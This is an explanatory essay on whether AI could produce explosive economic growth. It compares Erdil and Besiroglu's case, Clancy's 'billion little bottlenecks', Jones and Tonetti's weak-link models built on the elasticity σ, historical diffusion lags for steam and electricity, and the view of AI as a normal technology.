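| Land, energy or capital will run short | The world uses a small part of what is available | Unlikely |
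| Automation will take too long | Full automation should follow the first large effects within 30 to 40 years at most | Unlikely |
| Unreliable AI will need human supervision | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, with σ as low as a third | Unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past errors in measuring output have shown no consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research will prove harder than expected | AI workers could produce explosive growth without it | Very unlikely |
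| People will prefer goods and services from other people | Even if this protects a tenth of tasks, output could rise a thousandfold | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans. The comparison is imperfect because England wanted to keep the machines for itself, not to stop people from using them. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without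 stopping it.

They give the example of output rising ten-thousandfold, which would take growth of only about 12 per cent a year over 80 years but 30 per cent a year over 35. They also argue that a low σ delays growth more than it prevents it. When every task is essential, the last ones to be automated hold back all the others, so automating them raises output sharply.

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that, given near-complete automation, explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20 per cent would be unreasonably low. They thought even odds plausible without that condition too, but did not argue for it. Their estimate depends on the objections tending to succeed or fail together. If each "unlikely" objection had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, each "very unlikely" one had 5 per cent, and all were independent, the chance of all nine failing would be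 only about 27 per cent. They argue that the objections are not independent, because several need a low σ and because intelligence, if it turns out to be very good at solving problems, will help with most of the bottlenecks at once.

### Land, energy and physical limits

Sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could rise about a hundredfold even if each unit of it needed as much land and energy as today. This counts farmland and forest as room to build. At 30 per cent growth a year, a hundredfold rise would take about 17 and a half years. So these limits would not prevent explosive growth from starting, but they would end it within two decades unless each unit of output came to need less land.

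The limits on computation are much further off. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physics would allow 10⁴⁰ computations a year on Earth, enough for about 10¹⁷ virtual workers, or roughly ten million for every person alive. If each worker used as much energy as a person does now, energy would run out much sooner, after the number of workers had grown by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand.

The speed at which an economy can build is a more serious constraint on growth than the room it has. China's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for four decades, largely by adopting existing technology from elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu note that its growth peaked at about 15 per cent, and think that doubling that rate is not far-fetched if AI helps with building. Davidson adds that some firms already grow by 30 per cent a year, but a growing firm can hire workers and buy equipment from the rest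 of the economy, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the risk of a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. Since agriculture began, growth has sped up about thirtyfold and run into one major new bottleneck, the slowdown in population growth. That record implies about a 40 per cent chance of meeting another before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settled on a much lower figure, mainly because d could fall a long way before growth stopped accelerating.

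### Where Clancy and Besiroglu part

Matt Clancy uses robot inventors to show how the loop could lead to explosive growth, but he does not expect it to. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from June 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu both assumed AI that can do most or all human tasks, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the usual rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the probability at 65 per cent and Clancy at 10 to 20 per cent.

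Clancy and Besiroglu both thought that explosive growth would need automation to speed up sharply or become complete, and that some tasks would take longer to automate than others. Clancy's main evidence is that US growth stayed steady through twentieth-century automation, even though the rewards for automating the remaining tasks kept rising and research spending grew. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each did a narrow job and engineers had to redesign workplaces around them, whereas AI that can do anything a person can do would take over many tasks at once. Its developers can also improve it by buying more computing power. He expected enough computing power for 90 per cent of tasks to arrive no more than a few decades after enough for the first 20 per cent.

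Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" that together would keep slowing AI's spread into new tasks, though none would be enough alone. Crops take time to grow, and rockets take time to build and test. Some jobs leave so little data behind that a machine might have to learn them at the pace of an apprentice. Many professions require licences, and audiences still go to concerts when they could listen to better recordings. Some extra intelligence would go into competing efforts that cancel out, such as advertising for rival products. Sectors without bottlenecks would advance quickly, become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy.

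On testing, Besiroglu replied that a rich enough economy could launch a hundred rocket designs at once and skip years of trial and error. Parallel tests can replace only some sequential ones, because the best design for the second test often depends on the result of the first. Clancy fairly called such replies speculative, but the prediction that a billion bottlenecks will hold is speculative too.

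They differ most in how far they trust growth models outside the conditions economists built them to explain. Besiroglu thinks the agreement among several models, together with past accelerations in growth, justifies a high probability of explosive growth. Clancy trusts the models to show that growth would rise, but not by how much. He connects this to his doubts about AI, arguing that if economists cannot work out from limited data what a transformed economy would look like, a machine that reasons very well may also need real-world evidence that is slow to gather. By the end, Besiroglu thought any probability from 25 to 75 per cent was reasonable.

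### Forecasts in 2026

Economists as a group are much closer to Clancy's view. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast US growth, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while matching them on cost and reliability. The economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth in 2045–49, with the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles in the last column.

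| Group | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | Range if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 1.0 to 7.0 per cent |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 2.3 to 9.3 per cent |
| Forecasters with a record of high accuracy | 2.5 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 1.0 to 7.0 per cent |
| General public | 2.8 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 2.5 to 7.1 per cent |

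Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 per cent, but the typical expert, even when told to assume very capable AI, forecast growth far below 30 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, lists the economists' reasons for expecting slower growth. They expected AI to take a long time to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

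The survey tests Erdil and Besiroglu's claim only indirectly, because AI that can do most tasks may still be far from doing nearly all the work in the economy. It also closed in February 2026, before much of that year's progress in AI. But Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Faster progress in AI might therefore lead economists to consider the survey's rapid scenario more likely without moving their growth forecasts toward 30 per cent.

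Forecasts of AI progress itself have shortened. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) was still sceptical about the near term. He argued that if laboratories were close to a machine that learned as people do, they would not need to train models skill by skill, on web browsers or spreadsheets. On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) said he had changed his mind. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

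The speed of AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. AI struggled with school competitions in 2024 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research will suit machines even better, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI laboratories mainly want methods that work, and they can test for that.

Two weeks later, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, between Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. They disagreed about whether AI could improve itself enormously on a fixed stock of chips by making ever better use of them. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 per cent, and thought it slightly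 more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He can doubt an early intelligence explosion and still take explosive growth seriously, because the argument he and Besiroglu made in 2023 also works if machines take over ordinary jobs first. Neither he nor Kokotajlo attached a growth rate to these dates. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

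## The case that hard-to-automate tasks hold growth back

In growth-model terms, Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks" are weak links. How much they hold growth back depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. Economists are unsure of both.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol pointed out that industries whose productivity grows fast tend to shrink as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). In farming, for example, tractors and fertiliser let a few people feed everyone else, but nobody wanted to eat many times as much, so food got cheaper and farming's share of GDP fell. Manufacturing's share has also fallen in many countries. Industries whose productivity barely changes, including many services, become relatively more expensive and take up a larger share of spending. Economists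 call this Baumol's cost disease.

Hard-to-automate tasks slow growth. Suppose households always buy factory goods and childcare in equal amounts, and a unit of each takes an hour of work, so a pair takes two hours. If factories become ten times as productive, a pair takes 1.1 hours, and the same workforce can produce about 1.8 times as many pairs. If factories become infinitely productive, a pair still takes an hour. Output has doubled, everyone works in childcare, and the economy can grow only as fast as childcare becomes more productive.

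In Aghion and colleagues' model of automation, machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Automating another task raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but building more machines lowers it, because the goods they make fall in price faster than people buy more of them. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, these two effects can balance. Growth is then steady, and workers still earn around two thirds of all income even when they do almost none of the tasks.

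This fits the stable growth and income shares of the twentieth-century United States. But Aghion and colleagues chose the pace of automation that produces the balance, and they wrote that economists did not know enough to say what pace to expect. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested another explanation for the same history, that people may have invented new tasks for workers about as quickly as machines took over old ones.

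### Why infinite output of some tasks is not enough

With two groups of tasks, the usual formula for total output is

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ and Y₂ are the two groups' outputs, and the weights a₁ and a₂ reflect each group's importance. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the Y₁ term approaches zero as Y₁ grows. Y₂ alone then determines the total.

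For example, if σ = 0.5 and both weights are one, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). When Y₁ and Y₂ are both 2, Y is 1. With Y₂ still at 2, raising Y₁ to 200 brings Y to about 1.98, and no increase in Y₁ can take it past 2. If σ were one or more, an infinite Y₁ would make total output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a simple rule. Suppose that machines can do certain tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and that nothing else in the economy changes. If those tasks made up a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

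(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The rule works because, in a competitive economy, a group's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets in the first formula. Perfect automation removes a share s of that sum, leaving 1 − s, and the outer exponent converts the remainder into output.

| Tasks that machines do perfectly | Share of costs | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
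|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 per cent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but the last 5 per cent | 95 per cent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti start from the two thirds of GDP that goes to labour and assume that half of that share pays for cognitive work, meaning work someone could do remotely with a computer. They suggest that people may keep some tasks for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

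If machines never learn to do the last 5 per cent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The 3.6-fold gain before growth slows adds about 2.6 per cent a year to growth if it takes fifty years, and about 29 per cent a year if it takes five.

The rule also leaves out what displaced workers do next. If machines took over all cognitive work, and everyone who did it moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those tasks would double. With σ = 0.3, output would then rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for a one-off jump counts this extra labour, which is the main reason it gives larger numbers. Assuming that displaced workers would do the new tasks equally well is optimistic, since many accountants, for example, would be less productive than existing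 electricians at electrical work.

Computation is a real example of a task that has become almost free. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

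The essay accepts that AI may eventually speed up growth, but argues that weak links will delay most of the gain. Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, reports one of Jones's illustrations. In it, AI does all cognitive work, replacing half of all inputs to production, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. That figure requires σ to be about 0.2. If σ were 0.5, GDP would double.

In the weak-link formula, total output falls to zero if the output of any essential task does. Jones therefore thinks AI's dangers may arrive before its large benefits, for instance if someone used it to hack the financial system.

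### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They assume that a firm automates a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

They divide growth in total factor productivity into two parts:

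productivity growth = b + k(m − p)

Here m is how fast machines get better at their tasks, p is how fast people get better at theirs, k is capital's share of income, and b is p plus gains from all other sources, such as better products. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew 1.2 per cent a year and k averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that m exceeded p by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Multiplying 3.6 by 0.35 gives 1.26, which accounts for all the growth and leaves b at about −0.1.

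They then calculate that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at the same rate. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvement in them would have hardly mattered.

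The loss is smaller in individual industries. Freezing automation in 1950 would have reduced productivity growth in farming by at least 28 per cent. Freezing it in 1987 would have reduced productivity growth by at least 57 per cent in car making, 50 per cent in both retail and software, and 20 per cent in computers. One reason is that most of these calculations start later, which leaves less time for losses to build up.

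This result supports the weak-link view, because decades of progress on a fixed set of tasks would have achieved little. But it also implies that most growth came from giving machines new tasks, so an AI that learned new tasks much faster would raise growth.

The result depends on how many tasks machines have taken over, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that searches for sources and compiles reports, list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in different decades. For private business, the estimated automated share was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. On these figures, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year.

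If the true rate were half that, the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and b would rise from −0.1 to 1.1. Nearly all productivity growth would then have come from people getting better at their work or from other sources, and hardly any from machines improving faster than people. ChatGPT's estimate may be too high, because Jones and Tonetti asked only for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist. That leaves out newer human work, such as repairing computers, except where it counts as a new way of doing something old.

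The results also depend on σ. With σ = 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have reduced growth by at least 57 per cent. With σ = 0.5, it would have reduced growth by 134 per cent, so productivity would have fallen. The second result requires b to have been about −0.9 per cent a year for seven decades, so either σ is lower than 0.5 or ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation.

In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results and warn that the numbers will change. That draft put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more in every industry, and the March version put it at 3 or more.

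### Two projections

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. They set β at 3, close to the economy-wide estimate of 3.1. In their model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research. The feedback loop between output and research then speeds up automation.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, which they call a continuation of historical patterns, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, a break with the past, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. In both, people get better at their own tasks by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

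If past trends continue, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. That simulation starts in the early 2020s with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

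What happens in the long run depends on the last few human tasks:

| The last human tasks | If history continues | If all machines improve as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Singularity, but not this century | Singularity around 2060 |
| They shrink towards nothing but never quite disappear | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19 per cent a year | Singularity around 2060 |
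| Machines never do about 3 per cent of them | Growth rises for decades, then falls to about 0.5 per cent | Growth rises much sooner, then falls to about 0.5 per cent |

If past trends continue, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. Growth figures from the next few decades would therefore not show whether people will keep doing a few tasks forever.

The 19 per cent in the middle row is surprisingly high for a model in which weak links matter so much. Jones and Tonetti derive it from Φ (phi), their measure of the strength of the whole feedback loop. If Φ is below one, long-run growth is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If history continues, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 per cent, which gives 19 per cent. If Φ were 0.9, growth would settle at 9 per cent.

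Φ is roughly

(0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

where x is the yearly percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over, 0.5 is the rate at which people improve and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. With x = 1.7 and σ = 0.3, this gives just under one. With σ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, it gives 1.3, and growth explodes even if history continues. So this model does not show that weak links prevent an explosion. It shows that they can delay one for generations, and a modest change in σ could decide whether one ever comes.

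Charles Jones has since rerun the model. In slides he showed in May 2026, growth still rises only slightly if history continues, but rises further in the fast case, to 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040.

### How well economists know σ

There are few direct estimates of σ across tasks, so Jones and Tonetti use studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. When wages rise, firms can shift spending between their existing tasks and also hand more tasks to machines. The second option makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than tasks are, so these studies give an upper limit on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey by Gechert and colleagues with an average estimate of 0.3, as well as estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 from Young and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval.

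They also look at the share of national income that goes to the owners of computers. If σ were above one, that share would have grown as computing got cheaper and spread to more tasks. It rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent of output in US private business, but has since fallen to about 3 per cent, though computers are everywhere. This is good evidence that σ is below one, at least for computing. The statistics predate most of the spending on AI data centres, so the share may have risen again.

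*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets σ at 0.5, based on a 2019 estimate of how easily three broad groups of occupations replace one another. It notes that estimates range from below one to above one. A later draft by Jones and Tonetti apparently uses 0.2, according to a blog post about the paper, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). If so, Jones has used 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 within a single year. Under the rule for perfect automation, the gain from automating all cognitive work would be 11, 19 or 50 per cent, respectively.

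Uncertainty about σ weakens the specific forecasts more than the general argument. The computer evidence and the long stability of US growth would both be hard to explain if σ were one or more, and any value below one limits how much a fixed set of automated tasks can add to output. But a critic is right that nobody should rely on a forecast that assumes σ is 0.3 and would be very different at 0.5.

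Applying these estimates to AI is also risky, because they describe how firms responded to machines that each did a few jobs, often within the time it takes to replace equipment. With more time, firms can redesign their work so that they no longer need the difficult task. For example, grocers once employed assistants to fetch goods from behind a counter. Supermarkets removed that task without automating it, by letting customers fetch the goods themselves. If AI helped firms find such solutions, tasks that look essential today might turn out to be avoidable, and σ would be higher than past data suggest.

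### Whether automation could outrun the weak links

A low σ limits the gain from automating a given set of tasks, but the set can grow, which is why Davidson and colleagues found that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The formula from Aghion and colleagues gives a rough idea of the speed required. If σ = 0.3, β = 3.1 and the number of researchers grows 1 per cent a year, machines would have to take over 21 per cent of the remaining research tasks every year for technology to grow 10 per cent a year. That is about twelve times the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for all tasks since 1950. After a decade people would do only about a tenth of the research tasks they do now. Even that rate would be enough only if machines stayed plentiful. Davidson and colleagues do not show that AI will automate tasks nearly that fast.

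In Korinek and colleagues' model, fast automation can also produce rapid growth despite the weak links, at least for the next few years. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and, with σ at 0.5, GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Output in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than without AI, compared with 1.6 per cent higher in their modest scenario. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

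Very little of the gain in the extreme scenario comes from invention. By 2030 faster research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity, because research still needs physical work that the model does not automate. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate, since they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Still, AI in this scenario brings very fast growth for a while mainly by doing existing work.

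Critics of Jones and Tonetti argue that the past is a poor guide to this pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that very little in their model is specific to AI, and that an economist would have recognised its parts ten years earlier. He suggests several changes:

- Firms would aim research at the bottleneck tasks, because solving those would pay best. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion.
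- AI could improve itself. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research running ahead of other research.
- AI could make scientists better at finding and combining earlier work, which would change the idea production function itself.
- AI could help people with bottleneck tasks without replacing them. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task.

Faster improvement at the tasks people keep would matter even if σ is low and some tasks are never automated. Long-run growth would then equal the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent without much evidence. People could improve much faster than that if AI tools let an electrician, for example, rewire a house in half the time and later in a quarter of the time.

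The point about aiming research at bottlenecks is weaker than it seems. Firms have always had reason to automate whatever was most expensive, and as Clancy argued against Besiroglu, twentieth-century growth stayed steady even as the rewards for doing so kept rising. The historical rate of 1.7 per cent already includes that effort. AI would have to make the effort more successful, as well as better directed, to break the pattern. Coey does not build an alternative model and concedes that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build, so his list shows only where the projections could be too low.

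Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to be able to work as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to this expectation about robots. It also argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that this change is too recent to affect data that end between 2017 and 2023.

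That is a fair objection to the slow projection. In the model, faster-improving machines bring the singularity forward to about 2060, so Jones and Tonetti would presumably accept the conclusion if they accepted the premise. But the post's main evidence is the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer, and its author simply asserts that the trend extends to physical work. As a reason for caution, Jones's slides cite the more than 20 years of work on self-driving cars since a prominent US government competition in 2005.

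The author also argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer limit growth. This is only partly true, because the formula applies to any essential input, and Bayesian Investor expects energy, among other things, to limit growth after 2030. Replacing people with machines does change whether investment can remove the limit. An economy short of electricity can build more power stations, and robots can help build them faster and faster. Investment cannot produce more experienced kindergarten teachers nearly as quickly.

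Some human tasks may also matter less than their place in GDP suggests. Bayesian Investor accepts that robots may never replace people in dementia care or professional sport, but says industry could expand without automating either. As factory goods became cheap, however, care would take up a growing share of spending, as Baumol described. Measured GDP growth would then slow, and could be quite ordinary even while output of machines, energy and materials grew explosively.

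## The case that AI is one more general purpose technology

Besides weak links, another argument for slow change is that adopting a technology takes time. Even after a machine can do a task, firms have to find a use for it, redesign their work around it and train people, and governments may have to change the law. On this view, AI is a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and it would transform the economy over several decades. People would keep inventing throughout, because each new use of AI would need further inventions.

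*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen general purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet. Six of them arrived in the twentieth century. None ended the series, and some made later ones possible, as reliable electricity did for computer chips. They also led to new kinds of organisation, such as the joint-stock companies that paid for trading voyages by three-masted ships.

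### How long earlier technologies took

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that steam did not noticeably raise British productivity until after 1830. Before then, the industries that used it were too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

The economist Paul David gave the best-known account of this kind of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor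 and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but changed little else.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to line up with a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work, house them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still worked. David credited the change with about half of the speed-up in American manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

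Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973, but it grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 before slowing again.

| Technology | Early milestone | When the large gains came | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
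| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years |
| Factory electricity | Power stations, early 1880s | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | Transistor and basic system design, late 1940s | Late 1990s | About 50 years |

These lags depend heavily on the starting date. The lag for computers is about 25 years if counted from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and all three technologies were expensive at first and needed physical installation. The cases show that a technology can be important for decades before it raises productivity much, but they do not show how long AI will take.

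### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why a useful new technology can make productivity look worse at first. Firms that adopt it must also invest in new procedures, software, data and training. Official statistics count most of the cost of these investments but little of what they create.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit a year. For three years it assigns ten of them to redesigning the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten workers are building something valuable. In the fourth year they return to production, and with the new process each worker makes 1.2 units. Output rises to 120, and measured productivity rises by a third. Because the statistics left out the thirty worker-years invested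 in the redesign, they exaggerate both the fall and the later rise, part of which is a return on that investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

For the economy as a whole, the statistics understate productivity growth when unrecorded investment is growing faster than the stock it has already built up, and overstate it when that investment is growing more slowly. Growth is therefore understated early on, when firms invest a lot and get little output from it, and overstated later, when they mostly use what they have built. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock-market values to estimate the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software. Including it made US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

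Economists cannot use the J-curve to distinguish a slow success from a failure while it is happening, because the early statistics would look the same if firms spent years reorganising around a technology that turned out to be useless. Weak productivity growth is therefore compatible with large gains to come, but it is not evidence for them.

General purpose technologies have kept people inventing because much of the unrecorded investment they require goes into inventing new factory layouts, products, procedures and skills. During a diffusion lag, people do a large part of the work that eventually makes such a technology valuable.

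### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues asked which of three older inventions most resembles generative AI, which produces material such as text, images and code. The light bulb represents ordinary inventions, whose effect on growth ends once every workplace has them. The dynamo, which generates electricity, represents general purpose technologies, whose effect is like that of many ordinary inventions arriving one after another. The compound microscope represents inventions that give people new ways to invent.

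Baily and colleagues tested for a dynamo by looking for the three features of a general purpose technology, and for a microscope by looking for better observation, analysis, communication or organisation in research. Their 2026 article gives evidence on each:

| Test | Evidence in favour | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption | Half of US workers had used AI at work by late 2025 | Only 13 per cent used it daily |
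| Further inventions | Chat windows, coding agents, software that connects AI to robots | Many firms may not reorganise to use them well |
| Continued improvement | The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024 | Making models bigger brought diminishing returns by 2022 |
| Better research | Sharper telescope images, simulated experiments, drafts of papers | Checking AI's drafts may take as long as it saves |

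When judging continued improvement, they count only gains that do not come from spending more. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, but much of the improvement came from using more computing power and data. Cheaper computing is a clearer gain. A $349 graphics chip from 2007 did 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and a $299 chip from 2024 did 15.1 trillion, so each calculation cost nearly 60 times less.

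The evidence that generative AI makes research more productive is weaker. Baily and colleagues point to a 50 per cent rise in an index of US patents related to AI, but the index reached that level in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The index also measures research on AI, not research that AI made more productive. Scientists and programmers make up a larger share of the users of Anthropic's Claude than of the workforce, and since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research on investor calls. These figures show that researchers use AI, but they don't measure how much more researchers discover with it.

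In their 2025 draft, Baily and colleagues saw "substantial evidence" that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. In the published article they call the evidence "suggestive", though they still expect a noteworthy rise in productivity growth. They also note that the recent growth trend already includes gains from earlier computing and machine learning. If those gains are fading, generative AI will have to make up for the loss before it can raise growth above the trend.

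They also question whether generative AI learns the structure behind its data or only a collection of rules of thumb, which would limit its use in science. Its solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 is strong evidence that it can go beyond rules of thumb in mathematics, though sciences that depend on experiments could still be harder.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor turned this history into a framework for forecasting in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did. By "normal" they mean that it will affect society in the way other powerful technologies have, through four stages. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* calls them invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers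 in July, illustrated them with software:

- **Invention** produces new methods and abilities, such as language models that can write code.
- **Innovation** turns them into products, such as coding agents.
- **Adoption** is people learning to use the products. Programmers began by accepting whatever code the AI wrote, and later developed more careful methods.
- **Diffusion**, which Narayanan calls adaptation, is change in organisations, laws and whole industries. Companies might write software for themselves, for example, instead of buying it from software firms.

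Narayanan thinks diffusion takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He compares the idea of AI as a "drop-in replacement" for workers to replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor while leaving the shafts and belts in place.

The argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They expect the main limits to lie outside AI systems, where better models cannot remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows the consequences of the delay. They also argue that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that is easy to speed up,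 and that what remains is often slow because of regulation or because several parties have to agree.

Narayanan divides software development into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Writing code was about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, a team could finish at most one and a half times as many projects. Narayanan expects the other two parts to grow, because people will want more software when code costs less to write, and someone has to decide what that software should do and check that it works.

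He also argues that AI is often not reliable enough to work alone. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, in which case a firm can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, which makes it much less useful. Standard tests do not distinguish between these cases. When his team measured models from three leading companies over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

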